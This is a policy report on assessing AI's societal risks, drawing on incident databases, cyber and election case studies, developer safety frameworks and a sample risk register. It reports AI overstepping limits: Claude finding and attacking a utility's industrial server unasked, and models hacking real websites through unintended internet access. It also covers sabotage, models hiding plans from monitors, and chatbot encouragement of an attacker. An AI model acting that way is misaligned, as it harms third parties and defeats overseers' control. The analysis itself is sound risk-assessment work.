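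The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, treats concentration as a problem of accountability as well as competition, because decisions by a few companies could affect AI everywhere. Breaking up the largest companies would not necessarily solve this problem. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that powerful AI is harder to monitor when it is spread widely, so neither concentration nor wide distribution is automatically safe. Ten companies with equal market shares would produce a healthy concentration index of 1,000 even if they all sold surveillance tools to the same unaccountable government.

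Assessing accountability requires knowing who can give instructions to the strongest models, who reviews the records of their use, and whether a court, a board or an employee could stop an improper instruction. A developer can answer these questions about its own internal models before release. Outsiders would need access to the company's records and staff to check the answers, because chip counts and sales figures don't contain this information.

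## Incident reports and case studies

Outsiders rarely see how companies and governments use their strongest models, so they often learn of a harm only after a journalist, a court or a security firm has described it. Several organisations collect these accounts in public databases. The records are better suited to finding out how a harm happens than to estimating how likely it is, though the Berkeley profile and the EU Code both point developers to them for such estimates.

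### How the databases collect and code cases

The AI Incident Database took aviation safety records as its model. Anyone can submit a news article through a web form, and editors decide whether to accept it. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, so an accusation can qualify before anyone has confirmed it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted 962 incidents in March 2025, with between 1 and 58 press reports each. The total has since reached about 1,600, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*

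The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an almost entirely automatic monitor, described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events involving AI into incidents (which have caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could) and unrelated events. Another model writes an event's summary and labels from three of the articles about it. The OECD does not check whether the articles are true.

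In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 19,672 entries, twelve times as many as the AI Incident Database. Much of the difference comes from what the OECD counts. The hazards it recently recorded include an Indian test of an AI-guided attack drone and an investor's warning about human extinction. Warnings by the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, about AI and Russian disinformation led to two entries on consecutive days.

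The MIT tracker uses a language model to classify cases from the AI Incident Database and rate their severity. It doesn't collect cases itself. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) lists ten kinds of harm that the model rates, including damage to infrastructure and harm to democratic norms, but job loss and concentrated power have no category of their own.

Severity is hard to judge from press reports, even for people. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Several language models matched the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had matched each other, but the experts' own agreement was low. A single severity score from the tracker is best treated as one reader's opinion.

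### Why the counts follow the press

The number of reported incidents depends on three things, which Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, try to separate:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that someone reports

If the use of AI doubles, harm per use falls by a quarter, and the share of harms that the press reports rises from 1% to 2%, press reports triple (2 × 0.75 × 2) while total harm rises by only half.

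The most quoted trend is the rise in reports in the AI Incident Database. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, writes that they rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed 2024's by October. Over the same period, many more people began using AI and many more journalists began writing about it, which could explain part of the rise. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this isn't evidence that AI is safe, since more coverage of other topics, such as chip companies' profits, would also lower the share.

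Aviation has a milder form of the same problem. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, a 2026 paper on accident records, cites research showing that news coverage per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while such accidents became rarer. Aviation safety experts can correct for this because official investigators examine crashes, although only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report. AI researchers have much less information with which to make such corrections. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents had a public response from a company or person allegedly responsible.

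Press attention also determines which harms appear in incident databases. MIT finds that systems for generating images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents. A newspaper can print a fake photograph next to the real one, but a voter's gradually growing hatred of the other party is harder to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a 2026 study of incidents involving children, makes the same point about dependence on chatbots and subtle persuasion, which rarely produce a reportable event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, adds that the databases over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world.

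AI failures can also be under-reported as AI becomes routine and editors lose interest in ordinary failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, suggests that this growing under-reporting now outweighs the extra attention AI failures receive.

Researchers have two main ways to correct incident counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adjusts for the delay between an event and its report, for public attention, measured by Google searches, and for use, such as the miles self-driving cars travel. Mengesha and colleagues begin with a narrow question, estimate harm and use separately, and give no answer if the range experts consider plausible spans more than a factor of 100.

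Their own example shows how unreliable the raw numbers are. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The two matching entries for 2024 represented two conversations, while the 12 for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025. Only six of the 12 described individual people. Nearly all of the increase probably comes from a few entries about large groups. One of these is based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, so a single company's decision to publish a figure can multiply a count by thousands.

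New reporting laws will help regulators more than the public. EU law requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office within days, and California has a narrower law for the largest developers. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither law requires the authorities to publish the reports.

### What would have happened without AI?

A database entry records that AI was involved. A risk assessment needs to know what AI added, so the assessor has to estimate the chance, *q*, that the same harm would have happened anyway:

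harm added by AI = total harm × (1 − *q*)

If hackers with an AI assistant cause a $100 million blackout, and investigators think they had an 80% chance of causing it without AI, then AI added an expected $20 million in harm. Where AI made the harm larger or longer, the assessor counts the difference, such as two days for an outage that lasted three days instead of one.

The answer also depends on what "without AI" means. A developer could argue that the hackers would otherwise have used a competitor's model, so its own model added nothing. That may matter when one company is deciding whether to release a model. But if every developer makes the same argument, they will all rate their contribution at zero while the blackouts continue. To estimate the harm to society, the assessor should compare the case with a world in which no such model was available.

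### An intrusion at a Mexican water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used commercial AI to break into 11 Mexican government organisations and the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area, according to *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* by the industrial security company Dragos. Dragos' evidence is unusually direct because researchers at another firm, Gambit Security, recovered the attacker's files. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of them, mostly malicious scripts that AI wrote.

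The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and had Anthropic's Claude explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office to industrial equipment and identified it as a valuable target, though nobody had asked it to look for one. It then studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had entered the control systems. The wider campaign did steal large amounts of government data and civilian records.

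AI's main contribution was speed. Dragos estimates that Claude reduced days or weeks of tool-building to hours. The techniques were well known, and Dragos found no new ability to attack industrial equipment. That finding is more credible because Dragos sells the kind of monitoring it recommends in response, and so has a reason to stress the threat.

Without AI, a competent hacker could probably have stolen some of the same data, but more slowly and perhaps from fewer victims. The attacker probably would not have tried to break into the control systems, having shown no earlier interest in industrial targets and little knowledge of them. The case therefore supports assuming more attempts in the earlier grid model, but not a higher chance that an attempt succeeds, since this one failed at a password prompt.

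### AI-written scripts and American controllers

In August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that hackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers in water, energy, food and other plants. The agencies describe attackers who search the internet for exposed controllers, test scripts on them and disguise the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. They judge that the attackers are preparing to disrupt plants, which could cause damage including broken equipment and safety accidents.

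The agencies did not name the attackers. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had disclosed intrusions about two weeks earlier, allegedly by Iranian hackers. That allegation does not cover the activities in which the agencies established the use of AI, so the two accounts together do not establish an Iranian AI attack on American water utilities.

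An older campaign shows some of what hackers can do without AI. CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran, defaced operators' screens in 2023. It has since spent 18 months building tools to rewrite controllers' instructions and falsify the readings that staff see, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), which summarizes research by the security firm Palo Alto Networks. The group needed no secret flaw, because utilities had left the controllers open to the internet. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) describes the group as a growing concern.

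*q* is therefore high for a state-backed group with 18 months available, and much lower for a novice who could not have written a working script. AI's largest effect may be to let more people exploit existing weaknesses. A utility can remove the most basic of these by taking its controllers off the internet.

### Two correlated failures that AI did not cause

The two outages below are useful case studies because many systems failed together in each, though neither involved an attack or began with an AI model's mistake.

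| | Virginia data centres | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 10 July 2024 | 19 July 2024 |
| Cause | Failed surge protection on a power line | Faulty update to security software |
| Scale | About 60 data centres using 1,500 megawatts | About 8.5 million Windows computers |
| Cost | No blackout | About $5.4 billion for the largest US companies |
| Recovery | Hours | About ten days for 99% of machines |

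The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, reviewed the Virginia event. After the surge protection failed, automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. Backup systems at some data centres counted the resulting voltage dips. After three dips within a minute, they switched the data centres to backup power, where they stayed until someone switched them back.

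The grid suddenly had a surplus of 1,500 megawatts. Voltage and frequency rose, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. A much larger loss of demand could have caused power stations to disconnect to protect themselves, which can lead to a blackout.

These data centres mostly did ordinary computing in 2024, so the event would probably have happened without AI. AI makes a repeat more dangerous because it is the main reason companies are building so many more data centres. A developer would never discover this risk by testing its model, because the risk depends on the electrical settings of the buildings where models run. Although the centres had different owners, their similar protective settings were enough to make them react together.

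CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows. Its code supplied 20 pieces of data where an update expected 21, so computers tried to read past the end of the data and crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many of the machines by hand. Microsoft estimated that fewer than 1% of Windows computers had crashed, but many of those belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Parametrix, an insurance company that specialises in outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft.

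A conventional programming error caused the CrowdStrike outage, although the company advertises its use of AI. AI added no harm, so the outage should not raise anyone's estimate of how often AI fails. It can inform estimates of how much harm an AI failure could do, because it is a real example of the damage from a fault in one supplier's product.

An assessor would have to adjust that figure for a shared AI model. If the model runs on its supplier's computers, the supplier can restore the previous version for everyone, and recovery could take minutes instead of days. But while a crashed computer is obvious immediately, a model that slightly underestimates electricity demand might mislead dozens of utilities for weeks before anyone noticed.

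### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom polls had placed well behind, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

The court cited undeclared campaign funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, but did not estimate how many votes AI had changed. The intelligence documents that the president declassified two days before the ruling mainly concerned methods other than AI. They described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and a supporter who had paid promoters about $381,000, although Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. Officials also alleged that Russia was involved. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported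 that the tax authority had traced money from the National Liberal Party, one of Georgescu's opponents, to an influencer campaign that helped him.

The campaign may have used generative AI to write comments or make videos, but paid influencers and coordinated accounts could have done most of that work without it. TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which is also a form of AI, determined how many people saw the videos, and without it the campaign would probably have reached far fewer voters. The case should therefore count for much more in an assessment of recommendation systems than in an assessment of a general-purpose model.

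Georgescu won 2.12 million votes, about 350,000 more than the third-placed candidate. To keep him out of the runoff, about one in six of his voters would have had to stay at home, or one in twelve would have had to switch to the third-placed candidate. That is a large effect compared with the persuasion effects that researchers have estimated for whole campaigns. But fewer than 3,000 votes separated second and third place, so almost any influence could have decided which of those two candidates reached the runoff.

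The authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun, but George Simion, another nationalist, won 41% in the first round before losing the runoff to Nicușor Dan. This result also suggests that much of the demand for a nationalist candidate existed without the TikTok campaign of 2024.

Romania's institutions were harmed even if AI changed few votes. A court cancelled a national election after millions of people had voted, and many of them lost their chosen candidate. An assessor could reasonably rate the magnitude of the harm as high while remaining very unsure how much AI contributed to it.

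### The American midterms of 2026

Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the clearest cases of AI use came from the campaigns themselves. In October 2025, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee published an AI-generated video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, saying words he had said to a news outlet but not on camera. A month later, the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, published a video in which the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff appeared to mock farmers in words he had not said.

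The people who published the two videos did not hide their use of AI, so its role is established. Neither video is evidence that an election result changed. Without AI, the first campaign could have printed the quotation and the second could have hired an impersonator. AI made the videos cheaper and more convincing, but both appeared about a year before the vote, so opponents had plenty of time to reply and voters to forget.

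Money from the AI industry may have been a more important influence. In August 2025, investors and executives including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that wanted stronger safeguards. Other industries have long spent money this way, but these particular sums would not exist without AI. Incident databases are unlikely to list legal donations, although such donations are a more direct sign of concentrated power than fake videos are.

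The OECD entry on Taiwan's elections in the same month shows how a database can turn an allegation into a statement of fact. The entry describes AI-generated political videos that were "allegedly linked to Chinese actors". Below it, an explanation generated by a language model says that AI directly led to harm by polarising society. Researchers would have needed a comparison group to establish that, as in the persuasion experiments. An assessor should read the original articles before giving such an entry any weight.

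### Extremist attacks and chatbots

In May 2025, a man with extreme anti-natalist views, which hold that people should not have children, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four people. The FBI said in a court filing that he had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

The chatbot probably made little difference. Prosecutors alleged that an accomplice had supplied a large quantity of the chemicals, and officials said the accomplice also had a bomb recipe. The accomplice died in custody before a trial could test these claims. If they are true, the bomber had access to both chemicals and instructions without the chatbot. The case shows that someone planning an attack will ask a chatbot for help, but *q* is close to 1 here.

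In an earlier British case, a chatbot gave encouragement rather than information to a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed.

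Chail had wanted to get close to the royal family before he began using the app, and had applied for military jobs that might have allowed it. The judge found that he had murderous thoughts before he became psychotic. The chatbot therefore didn't give him the idea, but it may have strengthened his resolve at a time when a friend might have called the police. Nobody knows whether he would have gone to Windsor without it, so a reasonable range for *q* might be 40% to 95%. The assessor should use that whole range in the risk rating.

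Cases in which an attacker had used a chatbot will become more common in police files whether or not chatbots make attacks more likely. If half of all adults use chatbots, about half of attackers would probably have a chatbot history even if AI had no effect on violence. Investigators also now know to look for one. A better test would be to compare attackers with similar people who did not attack, and check whether the attackers had received more encouragement or more useful instructions from chatbots.

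### From single cases to frequencies

A single well-documented case can prove that a pathway to harm exists. The Monterrey case shows that attackers can recognise an industrial target without industrial expertise. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other intruders used AI and found nothing, or found something and kept their files hidden. Bengio and colleagues draw the same distinction for scams and fake intimate images, which are well documented, although systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

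The absence of recorded cases is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the upper limit on its rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 ÷ *n*. Suppose 500 utilities use AI for two years and nobody records an outage that AI caused. That is 1,000 utility-years, so the yearly rate could still be as high as 0.3% for each utility, or one or two outages a year across all 500. If investigators would recognise AI's role in only one in five of these outages, the limit rises to 1.5%, or seven or eight outages a year.

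Even this calculation assumes that the utilities fail independently. If all 500 rely on the same model, their records amount to two years of experience with one component. A component with a 50% chance of failing each year has a 25% chance of running for two years without a failure. When the supplier replaces the model with a new version, much of that record no longer applies.

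## How developers turn the evidence into risk ratings

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before there is any record of its effects on society, so it has to combine tests of the new model with evidence about older ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do this under safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out which severe risks the company assesses and who decides how to respond. The frameworks rely mainly on thresholds, which are levels of ability or risk that call for stronger safeguards.

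### Which harms have thresholds

The table covers each company's framework and its related research. The dates are those of the framework versions compared.

| Harm | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled critical infrastructure | Cyber tests and misuse monitoring | Threshold for cyberattacks | Threshold for cyberattacks |
| Concentration of power | Partly covered by a threshold for automated research | No direct threshold, but one for AI self-improvement | No direct threshold, but one for automated AI research |
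| Labour displacement | Monitoring | Tests on office work | Nothing in the framework |
| Damage to democratic institutions | Research and rules on use | Rules on use and misuse monitoring | Threshold for harmful manipulation |

None of the cyber thresholds covers an accident in which one model misleads dozens of utilities at once. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold concerns people who misuse a model to change beliefs or behaviour in high-stakes situations, so it excludes unintended polarisation. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on work from 44 occupations, but the company is not obliged to act on any score.

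Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and automated research. A model meets the research threshold if it could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. If a year's progress normally makes AI training nine times more effective, doubling the speed would make it 81 times more effective in a year (9 × 9).

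Anthropic included this threshold partly because very fast research could upset the global balance of power. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on what current models had done. Its policy recommends that any developer at this level show that even malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. That would directly guard against the secretly loyal models that Davidson and colleagues describe. But Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations on its own. The company itself plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff and models.

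Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although it reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it has released. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz finds the omission odd but accepts that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify. GovAI's finding that $10 billion attacks appear much easier than $100 billion ones gives some support to both views. It suggests that the more likely attacks are too small to count as catastrophes, so a policy limited to catastrophes will miss them.

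In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assigned job loss to its Economic Index and cyberattacks to its threat intelligence team. That team tries to measure what AI adds to an attack's speed, scale and depth, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). This monitoring is useful, but it starts only after people have begun to misuse a model.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a reader's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, prompted a discussion of why the company left out mass job loss. One participant argued that a model able to replace Anthropic's researchers could also replace workers in many other jobs. This is a reasonable inference about what the model could do, though not about whether jobs would actually be lost, so the research threshold could also serve as an early warning of labour displacement.

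### Why persuasion left OpenAI's list

In the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, OpenAI rated persuasion, along with cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, from low to critical. It gave GPT-4o a medium rating for persuasion in 2024. The April 2025 version tracks only biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI now handles persuasion through rules on how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of covert influence campaigns.

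The 2025 framework also introduced five criteria for deciding which abilities to track. C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks* lists the criteria as plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that an ability must meet all five. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

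Harms that happen suddenly and leave a clear record are more likely to meet these criteria. Mass job loss could easily reach the financial limit, but it usually develops over years, and governments can partly reverse it with retraining and benefits. Concentrated power may be almost impossible to reverse, but it is hard to measure. Requiring harms to meet every criterion therefore excludes some because the evidence is poor, even if the danger is great.

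The decision about persuasion is less clear-cut, because researchers can measure persuasion well. Most changes of opinion fade, but even a temporary one could affect an election, and the result lasts for years. OpenAI could reasonably doubt that persuasion alone would cause severe harm as it defines the term. But the change meant that OpenAI stopped rating each leading model's persuasiveness under the framework just as experimental evidence was growing.

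### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group reviews one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and advises the company's leaders on whether to release the model.

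Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that scores on a hacking exercise rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI began planning as though every new model might reach High. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, an unreleased model.

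OpenAI's definition of Critical includes the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI's December results fit this quite closely, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra found their own route through the hardened Zero Energy network. AISI says the results support the Critical rating for both models.

The test had no defenders and gave the models a head start, so its results are better evidence of the models' skill than of how often a real attack would succeed. A "Critical" rating measures ability, so it doesn't give the probability of a blackout.

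### What "low" risk means

Anthropic rates risk rather than ability. For sabotage by its own models, its August report multiplies three factors:

expected harm = chance of the problem × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

A problem with a 2% chance of causing $50 billion in damage would have an expected harm of $100 million if safeguards prevented 90% of the damage. Mowshowitz objects that this equation is true by definition and helps only if someone can measure the factors. Anthropic mostly supports its ratings with arguments about each factor, such as the claim that its models probably can't hide harmful plans from monitoring.

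Some of the evidence casts doubt on the last factor. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents before a review revealed it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that a filter against weapons-related requests had an eleven-month gap that the company overlooked. If safeguards prevented only 70% of the harm in the example instead of 90%, the expected harm would triple.

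Better models also make it harder to justify a low rating. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it needed more subjective judgements than it would like to rule out that a model had crossed its research threshold. In its August report, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in November that the report had understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating.

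When OpenAI was uncertain about cyberattacks, it instead acted as if the model might be at the higher level. That approach is safer when a mistake would be irreversible, but it can delay useful models that turn out to be harmless.

Companies can change the thresholds as well as the ratings. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. The 2026 policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused, less careful ones could set the pace. That could well be true, but any leading developer could use the same argument to justify continuing.

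### Scores from outside the companies

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Systemic Risk Index, which rates models on the EU Code's four specified risks. The index uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. Since developers may have trained their models on the published questions, the researchers score models only on altered versions. They make four small changes, such as rewording a request or asking the model to reconsider, and place the request in a realistic work setting with a job description and documents. Higher scores mean safer behaviour.

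The index can either average a model's results across all versions of an item or count only its worst response to each item. Across 18 models, worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than average scores.

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 73.7 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 |

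The last two models have the same average, but Llama's worst responses are much less safe. This matters for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can reword a refused request until one version works.

Some of the fall from the average to the worst-case score would occur even if no particular wording were especially effective. If a model responds safely 95% of the time and its responses to the five versions of a request are independent, all five will be safe only 77% of the time (0.95⁵), which is 18 points below the average. The size of the fall therefore depends partly on how many versions the researchers try.

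Users can also adjust the index for a model's general ability. With equal weights, a model with a safety score of 90 and an ability score of 64 gets √(90 × (100 − 64)), or about 57. The adjustment lowers the scores of more capable models because they are more dangerous when they misbehave, but a developer could improve the combined score simply by making its model less capable.

The manipulation scores are the least certain. In a small sample of reworded manipulation requests, a human checker judged that only half still tested the original harm. Of 21 users surveyed, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent. The index has no category for job loss or concentrated power, so its scores don't measure either risk.

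In 2025, Berkeley researchers proposed thresholds for a wider range of intolerable risks, including socioeconomic disruption. A threshold based on the unemployment rate would be easy to check, but a country would cross it only after the harm had begun. A threshold based on what a model can do, such as handling an insurance claim from start to finish, could give a warning before release, though some warnings would be false alarms.

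Barrett and colleagues also published a retrospective test of draft guidance from the Berkeley profile, applying it to existing foundation models. Such a test can show whether assessors can follow the instructions, but checking whether the resulting ratings are accurate requires comparing them later with what happened.

### A worked risk register

Suppose a company plans to release a general-purpose model that can work alone for several hours, talk on the phone and forecast electricity demand. Twelve neighbouring utilities and most of the country's large insurers want to use it. The company assesses the risks over the next two years, which include one national election. All the figures are invented.

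| Pathway | Evidence | Likelihood over two years | Magnitude | Confidence | Reassess if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model underestimates demand in a heatwave, and several utilities lose power together | Simulations, outage records, engineers' estimates | 0.05% to 2.4% | Very high | Low | Another utility adopts the model, or two make the same forecasting error |
| Executives use an unrestricted internal version to gain political power | Access logs, outside audit, theory | Unknown | Very high | Very low | Anyone gains access without logging |
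| Insurers replace trainee clerks, and 20,000 jobs disappear | Payroll data, tests on real claims, customer survey | 10% to 40% | Moderate | Low | Insurers let the model settle most claims alone |
| A campaign's chatbot changes the result of a close election | Persuasion trials, past election margins | 0.3% to 3.2% | High | Moderate | Polls narrow sharply, or a campaign starts using the model at scale |

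The company estimates the chance of a blackout by multiplying three probabilities: a 5% to 20% chance that the model makes a serious error during a heatwave, a 10% to 30% chance that operators then fail to correct it, and a 10% to 40% chance that reserve power is insufficient. The low estimates give 0.05%, and the high ones give 2.4%. The company counts the error as one event for all twelve utilities because they share the model.

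For the election, the company estimates a 30% to 80% chance that a campaign uses the chatbot widely. It then estimates a 1% to 4% chance that the campaign's candidate would otherwise lose by a margin small enough for the chatbot to overturn. Past election margins provide good evidence for the second estimate, but the first is mostly a guess about what campaigns will do. The row covers only the election result, so the company would need another row for polarisation.

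The 20,000 lost jobs are the total from all the AI models that insurers use. If the company expects to supply a fifth of the market, it should record its share as 4,000 jobs but rate the magnitude on the full 20,000, so that its small share doesn't hide the total.

The company also needs to set its risk tolerance before seeing the results. Suppose it will accept no more than a 0.1% chance of a very high harm over two years. The upper estimate for the blackout is 2.4%, which is 24 times that limit. A second, independent forecasting model that caught 80% of serious errors would cut the upper estimate to 0.48%, which is still too high. The company could then limit its own model to utilities in separate regions that can supply one another with emergency power, and assess the row again. Using the middle of the range instead would lower the estimate without reducing the risk.

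### Entering a risk that nobody can measure

Barrett and colleagues tell developers to track important risks, including those they cannot yet measure. In the register, the likelihood of executives misusing the internal model should stay "unknown". Writing "low" would treat missing evidence as a sign that misuse is unlikely, and a spreadsheet might count a blank cell as zero.

The entry should state what is missing and what the company will watch in the meantime. Here, the company has no record of similar attempts and no way to estimate how many of its executives would try to seize power, but it can count the people who can use the internal model without being logged. If there are 14, it can reduce that number to zero before release and ask an outside auditor to try to get around the logging. These steps would close one route to the harm, although the company still couldn't estimate its probability.

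The company also needs a rule for deciding what to do when it can't estimate a likelihood. For a harm that could be very large and irreversible, it could treat "unknown" as above its tolerance until the auditor has checked the safeguards. This matches NIST's advice to stop where catastrophic risks are present, which version 1.0 of its framework kept from the 2022 draft. A strict company might never release anything under this rule, so it should state in advance which findings would let it proceed. The register entry should also name the person responsible and set a review date, or the rating may stay "unknown" for years.

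### Who should assess harms with many causes

The company probably can't find out how many jobs all AI suppliers together will affect, although the register is written as if it can. The effects of AI on a society depend on employers, laws and existing institutions as well as on the model, and they spread across many organisations. Most people in the world don't use generative AI, so they don't appear in any developer's usage records, but it can affect their jobs and governments.

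One view, in line with how Barrett and colleagues divide the work, is that developers should do the assessment because they know their systems best. Unlike a statistical office, whose data arrive late, a developer can test an unreleased model, see which abilities are improving and delay the release.

The opposing view is that governments and statistical offices should calculate the total, because they can see the whole economy. They can add up the effects of competing models, compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, and require companies to provide data. They also have less reason than a developer to conclude that a profitable product is harmless. Experts in Saeri's survey assigned most of the responsibility for prevention to developers and public authorities together, but that doesn't settle who should do the calculation.

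Developers and a statistical office could share the work of estimating job loss fairly easily if developers gave the office their usage records to match with payrolls. Each developer would then use the national estimate in its own risk register. The same approach could work for infrastructure, with a grid regulator counting how many utilities rely on each model.

Concentrated power is harder to assess because the government itself may be gaining it. A ministry that uses AI to monitor its critics should not be the only judge of whether this threatens democracy. An independent audit office, a court or a parliamentary committee with opposition members would be a better judge, provided it could inspect the ministry's and the developer's records.

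Anthropic argues in its policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether those analyses are good enough. The company already requires an outside review when a report covers a model past its research threshold and leaves out important information. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Reviewers can find weak reasoning in one developer's report, but they would need data from the other developers to judge the combined effect on jobs or elections.
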